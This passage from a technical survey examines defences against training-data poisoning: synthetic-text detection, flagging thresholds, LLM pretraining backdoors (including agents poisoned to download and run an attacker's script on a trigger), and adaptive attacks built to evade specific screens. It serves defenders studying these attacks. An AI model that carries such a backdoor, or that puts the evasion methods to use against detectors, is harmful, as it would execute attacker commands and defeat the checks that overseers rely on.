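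If the coordinator has the questions, it can estimate $q$ from the infection-rate formula. At most 0.24% of the questions in the public collections were about the subjects that Liang and colleagues tested. If 5% of a contributor's questions are about one politician, the coordinator should find out why. The coordinator can also avoid the problem by supplying the questions itself.

The coordinator can also rerun some of the generation, provided that it has the same model and that the settings make the output repeatable. If a contributor altered a share $p$ of the answers, a random check of $k$ answers finds at least one altered answer with probability

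$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If 2% of the answers are altered, checking 50 gives a 64% chance of finding an altered one, and checking 150 gives a 95% chance. A match shows that the contributor used the model it named. That model may still be poisoned, so the coordinator has to examine it separately or accept only models from a source it trusts. The check is usually impossible for private records, because the hospital would have to hand over a generator that may reveal patients' data.

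### Detecting synthetic text

Some contributors will not disclose that their data is machine-generated. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a collection of text contains synthetic material without knowing which model might have generated it. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. Synthetic text tends to have a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and less variation in predictability across the models.

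SynthSentry compares these three measurements, $f$, with their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in human text from before language models became common:

$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for measurements that normally move together. Suppose two of them have a correlation of 0.8 in human text. A collection that is two standard deviations below the mean on both has a distance of 2.1. A collection that is two below on the first and two above on the second has a distance of 6.3, because that combination is rare in human text.

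In tests on four generators, the AUROC for telling synthetic documents from human ones was between 0.81 and 0.97. These figures are weak evidence because each test compared only 12 documents of each kind, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters, far fewer than today's models have. In a separate test on repetitive text that Myakala and colleagues wrote themselves, vocabulary variety alone ranked collections by their synthetic share slightly better than the combined score did.

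The false positive rate also depended on the documents used to set the threshold. When Myakala and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5% using the same 15 documents that supplied the averages, SynthSentry flagged 21% of clean legal and clinical text. With a threshold set from 100 separate documents, the rate was 4.4%. Screening is also slow. On a single processor core, the three language models would need between 155 and 294 days to screen a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although running them only on borderline text cut this by about 62%.

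Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to deceive the detector, and state that it is "not a security control". Even a perfect version would show only whether text was generated. A hospital that sends generated notes to protect its patients would score higher than an attacker who wrote the poison by hand.

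## Choosing a threshold and acting on a flag

To act on anomaly scores, the coordinator must pick a threshold and decide what to do with contributions that score above it. The right choice depends partly on how much poisoned data the pool contains, which the coordinator doesn't know.

### What errors cost when poison is rare

Suppose a pool holds one million samples, 250 of them poisoned, and the screen has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 238 poisoned samples and 9,998 honest ones, and about 12 poisoned samples get through. Of the roughly 10,200 flags, only 2.3% are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the pool is poisoned and the screen has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$,

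$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

This screen removes 42 honest samples for every poisoned one. That is worthwhile if a poisoned sample does more than 42 times as much harm as losing an honest one, which is often true in a pool this large because losing a random 1% of the data barely changes a model. The screen is harder to justify if somebody has to check every flag by hand, or if a flag amounts to accusing a hospital of sabotage.

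For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024%, or one honest sample in 4,200. A trusted set of 1,000 samples is too small to set a threshold for that rate, because only about one set of that size in five would contain any sample that scores above the threshold.

### Threshold rules and the number of attackers

The coordinator can fix the threshold in advance or derive it from the scores. Each rule makes some assumption about the attackers.

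| Rule | What it flags | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Scores above a set value | Honest scores stay below that value throughout training | Honest scores may drift as the model changes |
| Mean | Scores above the round's average | No attacker is extreme enough to shift the average | A crude attacker can hide a subtle one |
| Median | The worse-scoring half | At most half of the round's contributors are malicious | It flags half of the contributors even when all are honest |
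| Percentile | A set share of contributors (SD-CSFL takes them from both ends) | The attackers make up no more than that share | It flags the same share whether or not anyone attacks |
| Clustering | Everyone outside the largest group | Honest contributors resemble one another and outnumber the attackers | If attackers form the largest group, it keeps them and rejects the honest |
| Range learned in early rounds | Scores outside the early range | The early rounds contain no attackers | Early attackers help define what counts as normal |

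A fixed threshold is the only rule here that works the same way no matter how many attackers there are. It also needs the most prior knowledge, because the coordinator has to know what scores honest contributions get.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues try to learn this during training. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the coordinator compare the directions of the updates in the first 5 to 15 rounds, split the contributors into two clusters and treat the larger, denser one as honest. The coordinator records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that cluster's similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts an update with score $s_i$ only if

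$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z$$

In the tests, 5% to 25% of 50 contributors flipped labels so that the model would mistake one class for another. On one set of network traffic records, with 25% malicious contributors and five early rounds, the final model still recognised 77% of the attacked class, compared with less than 1% for four older defences. The advantage was much smaller on images of clothes, where the model recognised 92%, compared with 81% to 89% for the older defences.

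The method needs the first rounds to be free of attackers, although Sameera and colleagues present it as needing no prior knowledge of them. In the experiments, the attackers joined only after those rounds.

### When attackers win a round by chance

A rule that needs an honest majority needs one in every round, and a majority among all contributors doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 30 of 100 contributors are malicious and the coordinator draws 10 at random for each round. The chance that at least six of the ten are malicious is

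$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{x=6}^{10}\frac{\binom{30}{x}\binom{70}{10-x}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 3.9\%$$

Over 100 rounds, the coordinator should expect about four rounds with a malicious majority. The chance of at least one is 98%.

| Malicious contributors, of 100 | Drawn per round | Rounds with a malicious majority | Chance of at least one in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.4% | 33% |
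| 30 | 10 | 3.9% | 98% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.8% | 57% |

The third row matches the hardest tests by Zafar and colleagues.

If six attackers in such a round all have higher losses than the four honest contributors, the median rule flags the five highest losses and keeps one attacker alongside the four honest ones. Clustering keeps all six attackers and rejects everyone honest. The median rule is therefore safer in a bad round, although it also rejects honest contributors in most good rounds. Drawing more contributors per round helps both rules but requires more communication.

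### How many poisoned documents are enough

Whether 12 missed samples matter depends on how many the attacker needs. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Earlier work had usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

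In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran each combination three times, which gave 72 models.

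Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the rise in perplexity when they added the trigger to 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not prevent the attack.

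Producing gibberish is a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic says its team chose it because they could measure it without further training, and leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In smaller experiments, however, the number of poisoned samples also mattered most for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect.

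Adding clean text may help more against attacks that cause general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates a model's loss of quality on clean text to the share of corrupted tokens, which the added text lowers.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

A more dangerous backdoor seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison trained the models to download and run an attacker's script when they encountered a trigger. The researchers counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 tries.

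When 0.1% of the training text (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 93% of prompts that mentioned a folder named "anthropic". The smallest agent, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts. Hu and colleagues also tried that trigger with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

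They conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall, though their own figures suggest a less demanding standard for the rare trigger. In their comparison run, cutting the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0.8%, so a screen that caught 90% of the poison at random might have about the same effect. But an agent that runs an attacker's script on 0.8% of triggered prompts is still dangerous, and they did not test smaller amounts of poison with the much stronger folder trigger.

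Evidence on whether later training removes the poison is mixed. In the agent experiments, the backdoor survived every stage of clean training and grew stronger with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted preferences and found that larger models kept less of them after fine-tuning. The share that remained fell from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 1.3 billion. The two studies planted different behaviours, so their results don't contradict each other, but a coordinator shouldn't rely on later training to remove poison that a weak screen misses.

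### The true positive rate a screen needs

If a model can train on $m$ poisoned documents without harm and the attacker submits $N$, the screen needs a true positive rate of at least $1-m/N$. The gibberish experiments suggest that $m$ is about 100.

| Poisoned documents submitted | True positive rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The screen in the first example leaves about 12 documents out of 250, which would very probably stop this attack. But an attacker who knows the screen catches 95% can submit 5,000 documents and expect 250 to pass. The coordinator therefore needs to limit how much any one source can contribute as well as improve the detector. Anthropic argues that attackers are already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages into a training set, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect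 the data after the attacker has committed to the poison.

These calculations assume that each document is caught or missed independently. But documents made from one template may all be caught or all be missed, so a detector with an average detection rate of 95% might miss an entire attack.

The number of poisoned examples is also only a rough guide to the danger. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) held the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only the choice of poisoned examples. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A screen that catches most of the poisoned examples but misses the most effective ones may achieve little.

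False positives become the bigger problem in larger pools, because the attacker still contributes only 250 documents while the number of honest documents grows. If honest documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on some 155 million of them. A false positive rate of 1% would flag 1.5 million honest documents, and only about one flag in 6,500 would be correct.

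### Honest contributors who look malicious

Uneven data make honest contributors with unusual patients look malicious, and an overall false positive rate can hide how often they are flagged. Suppose anomaly scores average 0 at 90 general hospitals and 1.5 at ten children's hospitals, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the scores follow normal distributions, a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the general hospitals and 44% of the children's hospitals, although the overall rate is only 9%. If flagged updates are excluded, the shared model loses nearly half of what it could have learned about children in that round. If it then gets worse at reading children's scans, the children's hospitals may look even more unusual in the next round.

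Dou and colleagues ran a test in which every contributor was honest, so any flag was a mistake. The data were split unevenly. On CIFAR-10, for example, half of each class's images went to a tenth of the contributors. Across the five datasets, an older detector called FLAME flagged between 35% and 44% of contributors, and another called DeepSight flagged at most 8%. These figures are only a rough indication because they come from the tables with known errors. The tables also count the excluded contributors without identifying them, so it is unclear whether those with the rarest data were excluded most often.

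GShield is designed to remove "low-quality" updates as well as malicious ones, which means excluding some honest contributors. It measures quality by similarity to the dominant group, so a small hospital with few scans could fail in every round. Sameera and colleagues measure the accuracy of the final model, which can stay high when the excluded patients are a small part of the test data.

A coordinator can measure the problem by calculating the false positive rate separately for each known group of contributors. It could also give each group its own threshold, so that children's hospitals, for example, are compared with one another. Separate thresholds only work if the coordinator can verify which group each contributor belongs to. Otherwise an attacker can claim to be a children's hospital and face a looser threshold.

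### What to do with a flagged contribution

Discarding flagged contributions is the simplest response. It does little harm when the flags fall at random on a large pool, but much more when they fall on the only scans of a rare disease.

For model updates, the coordinator can reject a single update or ban the contributor. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged update for that round only, partly because a permanent ban would remove honest contributors. If a screen wrongly flags 5% of honest updates and the errors are independent, an honest contributor has a 92% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 rounds, so banning after one flag would eventually remove nearly everyone. Banning after repeated flags is safer, but hospitals with unusual data will still be flagged more often than others.

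Quarantine keeps a flagged contribution out of training until the coordinator has more evidence, such as results from a better detector or other suspicious samples from the same source. It delays the use of honest data that was flagged by mistake, and the coordinator has to store possibly poisoned data securely in the meantime.

Giving a flagged update less weight lets the model still learn something from a hospital with unusual data, but it also lets through some of the poison. If the coordinator cuts a weight from 10% to 1%, an attacker can cancel the cut by multiplying its update by ten, unless the coordinator also limits the length of updates.

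Human review is slow: at one minute each, 10,200 flags would take one person more than four working weeks. Reviewers can also release poisoned samples that the detector caught. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, inspectors caught less than 14% of images that an attacker had altered without changing the label. If a detector flags 95% of such images but a reviewer releases every one that looks normal, the combined true positive rate is about 13%. Review suits wrong labels and questions about where data came from, but it is a poor way to clear samples whose poison isn't visible.

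If the flag comes after training, the coordinator may have to retrain without the contribution. This response takes the most compute, although the coordinator can start from a copy of the model saved before the poison entered. Continuing to train on clean data takes less compute. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain the pattern.

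### What official guidance recommends

The main government advice on these questions is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends running anomaly detection before training to find and remove suspicious data points, and cleaning the data again before every later training or fine-tuning run. If stored data fail an integrity check, the organisation should abort the training run and audit the whole database. If the content behind a web link has changed, the dataset's maintainers should remove the item or flag it for further review.

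The guidance gives no threshold or target error rate. It describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor" and prescribing exact methods as impractical. That is fair given the evidence, but it gives a coordinator no way to tell whether a screen is good enough.

The 250-document study showed that far more clean text made almost no difference to a backdoor. This undermines the NSA's suggestion, made five months earlier, that when poisoned examples are few, adding enough clean data to outnumber them can make the model "forget" them.

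Another suggestion, more useful for data from the web, is to accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. The rule would also exclude legitimate material that appears in only one place, which makes it unsuitable for hospital records.

### Limiting the harm from undetected poison

The NSA also recommends combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. This doesn't follow if every model trains on the same pool. Partition-based training makes sure of it by dividing the pool into separate parts, training one model on each and letting the models vote. Each poisoned sample can then influence only one model and change at most one vote. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then $k$ poisoned samples cannot change the result as long as

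$$n_1-n_2>2k$$

Suppose the coordinator divides the million samples from the first example among 50 models. For one scan, 40 models vote "tumour" and 10 vote "no tumour". With a lead of 30 votes, the answer cannot be overturned by 14 or fewer poisoned samples, whatever they contain. That covers the 12 or so that passed the screen, but not all 250, which could reach every model.

Unlike the detectors in the earlier sections, the guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the poison. It is also pessimistic, since it assumes one bad sample is enough to control a model. If the 250 samples were spread evenly, each model would receive only five.

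Splitting the data among 50 models lowers accuracy because each model learns from only 2% of it. If the pool contains 100 scans of a rare disease, each model sees about two. The coordinator also has to run all 50 models for every prediction. Voting works well for labels but less well for language models, which can give many different correct answers to the same question. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check or restrict commands before the agent runs them.

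In federated learning, the coordinator can divide the contributors instead of the samples. If 100 hospitals are split into ten groups that each train one model, three malicious hospitals can corrupt at most three models, which would not change the outcome of a nine-to-one vote. Thirty malicious hospitals could reach all ten groups, so the method works best when there are few attackers. If a hospital is flagged late, the coordinator has to retrain only the model from its group.

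## How screening holds up when the attacker knows the detector

Most detection rates in the earlier sections were measured against attackers who did not adapt to the screen they faced. Real attackers can read the paper that describes a screen and can often download its code. A screen that works only when nobody tries to evade it still stops careless attackers, but a coordinator needs to know that it stops only those.

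### What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker knows the screening method and designs its contribution to pass. Let $c$ be the contribution, $s(c)$ its anomaly score, $\tau$ the threshold and $H(c)$ the harm that $c$ does to the finished model. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{c}\; H(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(c)\le\tau$$

An attacker who prepared for a different defence solves the same problem, but with that defence's score in the constraint instead of the detector's. Catching this attacker is therefore little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who knows how it works.

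A paper can report perfect detection if it tests only attackers that prepared for a different detector. Suppose a coordinator rejects any hospital's model whose loss on a synthetic test set exceeds 0.5. An attacker that prepared for a filter comparing the directions of updates sends a model with a normal update direction and a loss of 0.9, and the coordinator rejects it every time. If another attacker watches the loss during its own training and sends a model that scores 0.45, the coordinator accepts it.

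Attackers differ in how much they know.

| What the attacker knows | What this allows |
|---|---|
| The method | Choosing a kind of harm that the score does not measure |
| The threshold | Doing as much harm as the screen tolerates |
| The test data or the detector's parameters | Computing its own score before sending anything |
| Other contributors' updates | Predicting where a median or percentile will fall |

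Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows at least how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

The attacker's goal also matters. To damage a model's overall performance, an attacker has to change answers that the test set checks. The constraint is much easier to satisfy with a backdoor, because it changes answers only on inputs with the trigger.

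*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against "dynamic" attackers, who decide in each round whether to send poison or behave honestly. Such attackers can defeat rules that assume a steady number of malicious updates. Changing their behaviour over time does not make them adaptive in the sense used here, because in this threat model they do not know how the coordinator combines updates.

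EnCAgg's coordinator starts with at least two contributors it knows to be honest. It generates synthetic updates at the edge of the honest cluster to connect it to honest contributors whose updates lie further out. An attacker who knew this might place its own update where a synthetic update would connect it to the cluster too.

### Three screens and the attacks they faced

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL against an attack they call adaptive, which they took from an earlier paper. SafeFL's clustering rule made the correct decision in 94% to 97% of cases. Their threat model gives the attacker every contributor's model and the rule for combining updates, but does not mention the synthetic test set.

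The plots in the SafeFL paper suggest that this attacker either did not target SafeFL's score or did so poorly. At round 750, malicious models had clearly higher losses on the synthetic data than honest ones, under this attack and the five others plotted. An attacker targeting SafeFL would lower that loss first.

Alharbi and colleagues describe all five attacks they used on SD-CSFL as strong adaptive methods, chosen because they can evade defences. All five come from earlier papers, so none could have been designed to evade SD-CSFL's entropy score. A3FL does adapt its trigger, but to the shared model rather than to the screen. The team has also released its synthetic images. If a coordinator reused them, an attacker could compute its own entropy exactly and would only have to guess the other contributors' scores.

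The backdoor attack that Zafar and colleagues used comes closest to a real adaptive test, because its last step restores ordinary accuracy, which is nearly what their screen measures. The fixed threshold missed almost all of these updates. The attackers did not have the coordinator's synthetic images, so attackers who had them could do at least as well.

The screen with the worst reported detection rate of the three also faced the attackers who came closest to targeting its score. The attacks and datasets differ too much to compare the rates directly, but SafeFL's and SD-CSFL's higher rates should not count as evidence of how well they detect adaptive attackers.

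### Filters for raw samples

Koh and colleagues tested the older statistical detectors against an adaptive attacker by writing the detectors into the attacker's optimisation problem as constraints. The detectors were based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular vectors. With 3% poisoned data, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's error rose from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks that ignored the detectors failed against them.

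Koh and colleagues broke the assumption that poisoned samples lie apart from other data by placing theirs close to one another. If a detector scores each sample by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the pool, a lone poisoned sample might score 4.0, but six poisoned samples within 0.1 of one another would each score 0.1 or less. A detector that measures distance to a trusted set does not have this weakness, because it does not count the attacker's samples as neighbours.

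Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that a trained network represents poisoned and clean samples differently. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that backdoors don't always produce this separation, although researchers had seen it in so many attacks that it looked like a general property. The paper's attacks made the trigger a less reliable clue to the label, so the network did not learn to represent the poisoned samples as a distinct group.

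The weaker clue also made the backdoor harder to learn, so the attack needed a further technique to raise its success rate again. Some of the same researchers developed confusion training, which does not rely on this separation. This helps explain why it caught attacks that the older detectors missed.

### Updates within the honest spread

Attackers who send model updates can hide malicious changes within the natural differences between contributors' updates. If honest values for one parameter average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, a malicious value of 0.07 looks ordinary. The attacker hopes that thousands of these small, harmful shifts add up. "A Little Is Enough" applies such shifts to each parameter separately, while the Min-Max attack limits the distance between the whole malicious update and the honest ones.

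Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), who also built the defence FedREDefense, found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that such attacks often achieve less than their designers intended. An attack that plans each round separately tends to push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. In a test on MNIST, two older attacks reversed their push on more than a third of the parameters between consecutive rounds for most of the training, so much of the damage cancelled out.

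The PoisonedFL attack pushes the model in the same randomly chosen direction in every round. Suppose a defence lets through only 5% of each malicious push, and the attacker pushes one parameter by 1.0 in each of 200 rounds. The parameter moves by 10 if every push goes up, minus whatever honest updates pull back, whereas the pushes would cancel out if half went up and half went down. The attackers also watch how the shared model moves, and send smaller updates when it stops moving in their chosen direction.

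PoisonedFL's attackers see no honest data or updates and do not know which defence the coordinator uses. The attackers in "A Little Is Enough" and Min-Max, by contrast, could see every honest update. PoisonedFL's main tests had 1,200 honest contributors and 240 fake ones. The table gives the finished model's error rate on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%.

| Defence | No attack | "A Little Is Enough" | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
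|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34% | 35% | 95% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum, which keeps updates close to their neighbours | 35% | 35% | 45% | 90% |
| Median of each parameter | 34% | 34% | 55% | 90% |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with one trained on clean data | 35% | 34% | 34% | 89% |
| FLAME, which clusters and clips updates and adds noise | 38% | 35% | 37% | 80% |
| FLCert, which trains separate models on groups of contributors and lets them vote | 38% | 40% | 38% | 90% |
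| FLDetector, which checks each update against the contributor's history | 34% | 38% | 90% | 90% |

The older attacks may do better in their inventors' own tests. But "A Little Is Enough" raised the error by less than four percentage points under every defence in the table, so keeping malicious updates within the spread of honest ones is not enough to do harm. PoisonedFL ruined the model under all of those defences. With only 60 fake contributors, it broke every defence tested on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

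The FLDetector and FLCert rows show clearly which assumption failed. FLDetector relies on honest contributors being consistent from round to round and attackers being erratic, but PoisonedFL's attackers are very consistent. FLCert is a form of the partition-based voting in the previous section. Its guarantee still holds but covers only a small number of attackers, and 240 fake contributors spread over ten groups can reach every group.

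Xie and colleagues then tested three defences against their own attack. One detector flagged contributors whose updates kept the same direction for too long. Another flagged updates that were too similar to one another, and they gave this detector the number of fake contributors. Both worked on the original attack. The first failed once the attackers reversed roughly 8% of the directions at random in each round. The second still worked when the attackers added a little random noise, and failed only when the noise was about 1.2 times as large as the update. Even with these changes, the attack ruined the finished models. The third defence shrank the total change to the model. This lowered the error, but it stayed high because shrinking the change does not alter its direction.

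Hospitals are less exposed to this attack than phone apps, because a hospital consortium usually knows its members, whereas anyone can simulate hundreds of phones on a laptop. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is harder to carry out in such a consortium. A coordinator with any real test data would also notice that the model did no better than chance, so the attack would waste everyone's training but would not put a bad model into use.

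None of the eight defences in these experiments tests models on synthetic data, but such a test may not do much better. When the attackers shrink their updates to get past a filter, each malicious model stays close to the shared model it started from and may score about as well on the test set.

### When the attacker recovers the synthetic data

Contributors in federated learning can recover synthetic data from the shared model just as the coordinator can, because each of them receives that model, usually many times. SafeFL builds its test set from the early shared models, so a malicious contributor that kept its copies could build a similar set and check its own model's loss on it. The two sets would differ, because the optimisation starts from a random point and many datasets can reproduce the same sequence of shared models.

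Some older attacks need to know what honest updates look like. Xie and colleagues also tested whether synthetic data recovered from shared models could supply this. They assumed 40 rounds without attacks, recovered data from the shared models of those rounds, and gave each fake contributor 50 synthetic samples. The data were fairly good, as a classifier trained on them alone had an error of 9.9% on real MNIST digits and 24.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

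Two older attacks gained little from using synthetic data. On MNIST, they raised the error by at most 3.3 percentage points under four defences, and in some cases not at all. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest rise was from 15.4% to 25.5%, under a defence that averages updates after dropping each parameter's extreme values. The same attacks usually did more damage when the attacker could see real updates from honest participants. PoisonedFL, which uses neither synthetic data nor honest updates, produced errors between 72% and 89% in these settings.

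This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment used synthetic data to imitate honest contributors, not to test an attack against a particular screen in advance. To pass SafeFL, an attacker needs only a test set on which models rank in roughly the same order as on the coordinator's, which may be easier to obtain than a good imitation of everyone's updates.

### Poison made with generative models

Two attacks from 2026 use generators to make poisoned training data for federated learning. The malicious contributors then produce their updates by training on this data in the ordinary way.

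*PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of earlier poisoning with GANs. A GAN tends to produce samples that are too similar, which makes the updates trained on them too similar as well, and a detector that looks for unusual uniformity can find them. PCDM instead uses a diffusion model, which builds each image by removing noise step by step and gives more varied results. In plots, the malicious updates are spread out among the honest ones. Eight detectors that did well against flipped labels all struggled with PCDM.

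The damage varied widely between datasets. With 30% malicious contributors and evenly divided data, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.1% on MNIST and from 76.3% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10. Plain label flipping lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.9%, so the generator added only about one percentage point of damage. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 37.3%. Sun and colleagues say PCDM remains the most effective attack on unevenly divided data, but in their results an older GAN-based attack reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy more in that setting.

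They also ran PCDM against three robust ways of combining updates, with a larger network.

| Method | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: 30% malicious | CIFAR-100: no attack | CIFAR-100: 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

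The paper overstates its results when it calls PCDM a substantial threat to every defence in this test. Multi-Krum lost less than one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, although it had already lost almost seven points before the attack began. LASA, which filters each layer of the network separately, preserved most of the accuracy on CIFAR-100 but gave hardly any protection on CIFAR-10.

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) aims to cause one kind of error instead of general damage. Its generator produces images that look like one class but carry the label of another, so that a factory's inspection model might mistake one type of defect for another. Liu and colleagues tested each of three defences on one dataset, with 20 contributors, 40% of them malicious.

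| Defence and dataset | Attack success rate of three older attacks | Attack success rate of PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, faults on power lines | 9% to 13% | 56.5% |
| RLR, which adjusts the learning rate, on steel defects | 25% to 55% | 70.0% |
| Krum, which keeps the most central update, on surface textures | 10% to 25% | 75.0% |

The success rates under FLAME exactly match 2, 3 and 13 hits out of 23 test images, so that row is probably based on very few images. The abstract also states that PoiCGAN's success rate is 83.97% higher than that of older attacks, but in the results section 83.97% is its average success rate without a defence, and its lead over the older attacks is 16 to 31 percentage points.

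PoiCGAN cites Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes the attacker knows the defence, but its generator doesn't use that knowledge. Liu and colleagues chose the generator's training time to balance attack success against ordinary accuracy, not to get past FLAME or Krum. PCDM is broadly similar, since its designers tuned it to keep one general measure of distance between models low. An attack tuned to a specific defence might do better than either.

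A synthetic test set might catch PoiCGAN, since the attack needs no trigger and affects every image of one class, but an overall accuracy score could miss it. If a model would otherwise score 97% on ten equally common classes, getting one class completely wrong lowers the score to about 87%, which still passes an 80% threshold. Scoring each class separately would reveal the problem, although an honest contributor with no examples of that class could fail in the same way.

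### Two theoretical limits

A simple bound applies to every screen. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest contributions and $Q$ the distribution of an attacker's. Whatever rule the coordinator uses,

$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker reduces this distance to 0.1, a screen with a false positive rate of 5% can catch at most 15% of the poison. The bound does not measure how much harm such an attacker can still do.

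In 2023, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues asked, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, whether a defender can recognise backdoors from the training data alone. Their argument has three premises:

1. A backdoor is a feature of the data, meaning a pattern that goes with a label.
2. Honest data also contain features that appear in a minority of samples and strongly predict a label.
3. The defender has no further information about what honest data look like.

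Suppose 2% of the scans in a pool have a small mark in the corner, and all of these are labelled "tumour". The mark may come from a scanner in a cancer ward, or a contributor may have added it to plant a backdoor. If the pool is identical in both cases, every detector gives the same result for both, so it either raises a false alarm or misses an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in general is impossible without further assumptions.

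Coordinators can often reject the third premise because they may have a trusted set, know which contributor sent which scan, or be able to ask the hospital about its scanners. The result also does not show that actual attackers succeed in imitating natural features, though some come close, as in subliminal learning, where the training data contain nothing visibly wrong.

To make up for the missing information, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Roughly, this means that adding one more training example with the backdoor changes the model's predictions more than adding one with any other feature. They built a detector with a guarantee under this assumption. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose a weaker trigger, but will then probably need more poison or have to accept a lower success rate.

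The second limit concerns finished models. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used two constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to prove that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find.

The first backdoor adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any model. The model changes its answer only if the input carries a valid signature, which can't be produced without a secret key. If digital signatures are secure, a tester who can only feed the model inputs and read its answers will never find an input on which it differs from the clean version. Screening with a synthetic test set has this limit. Someone who inspects the network itself may notice the added machinery.

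The second construction withstands inspection of all the parameters and the training data. It covers only certain simple models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution, and the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

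In both cases the attacker controls the training of the whole model. A contributor who supplies 1% of the samples does not have that control, and neither does one whose update the coordinator averages with 99 others. The proofs do not show that such a backdoor would survive averaging. They apply more directly to a coordinator who starts from a checkpoint trained by a stranger. They also do not settle whether a defender could disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding noise to every input.

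### How defenders can respond

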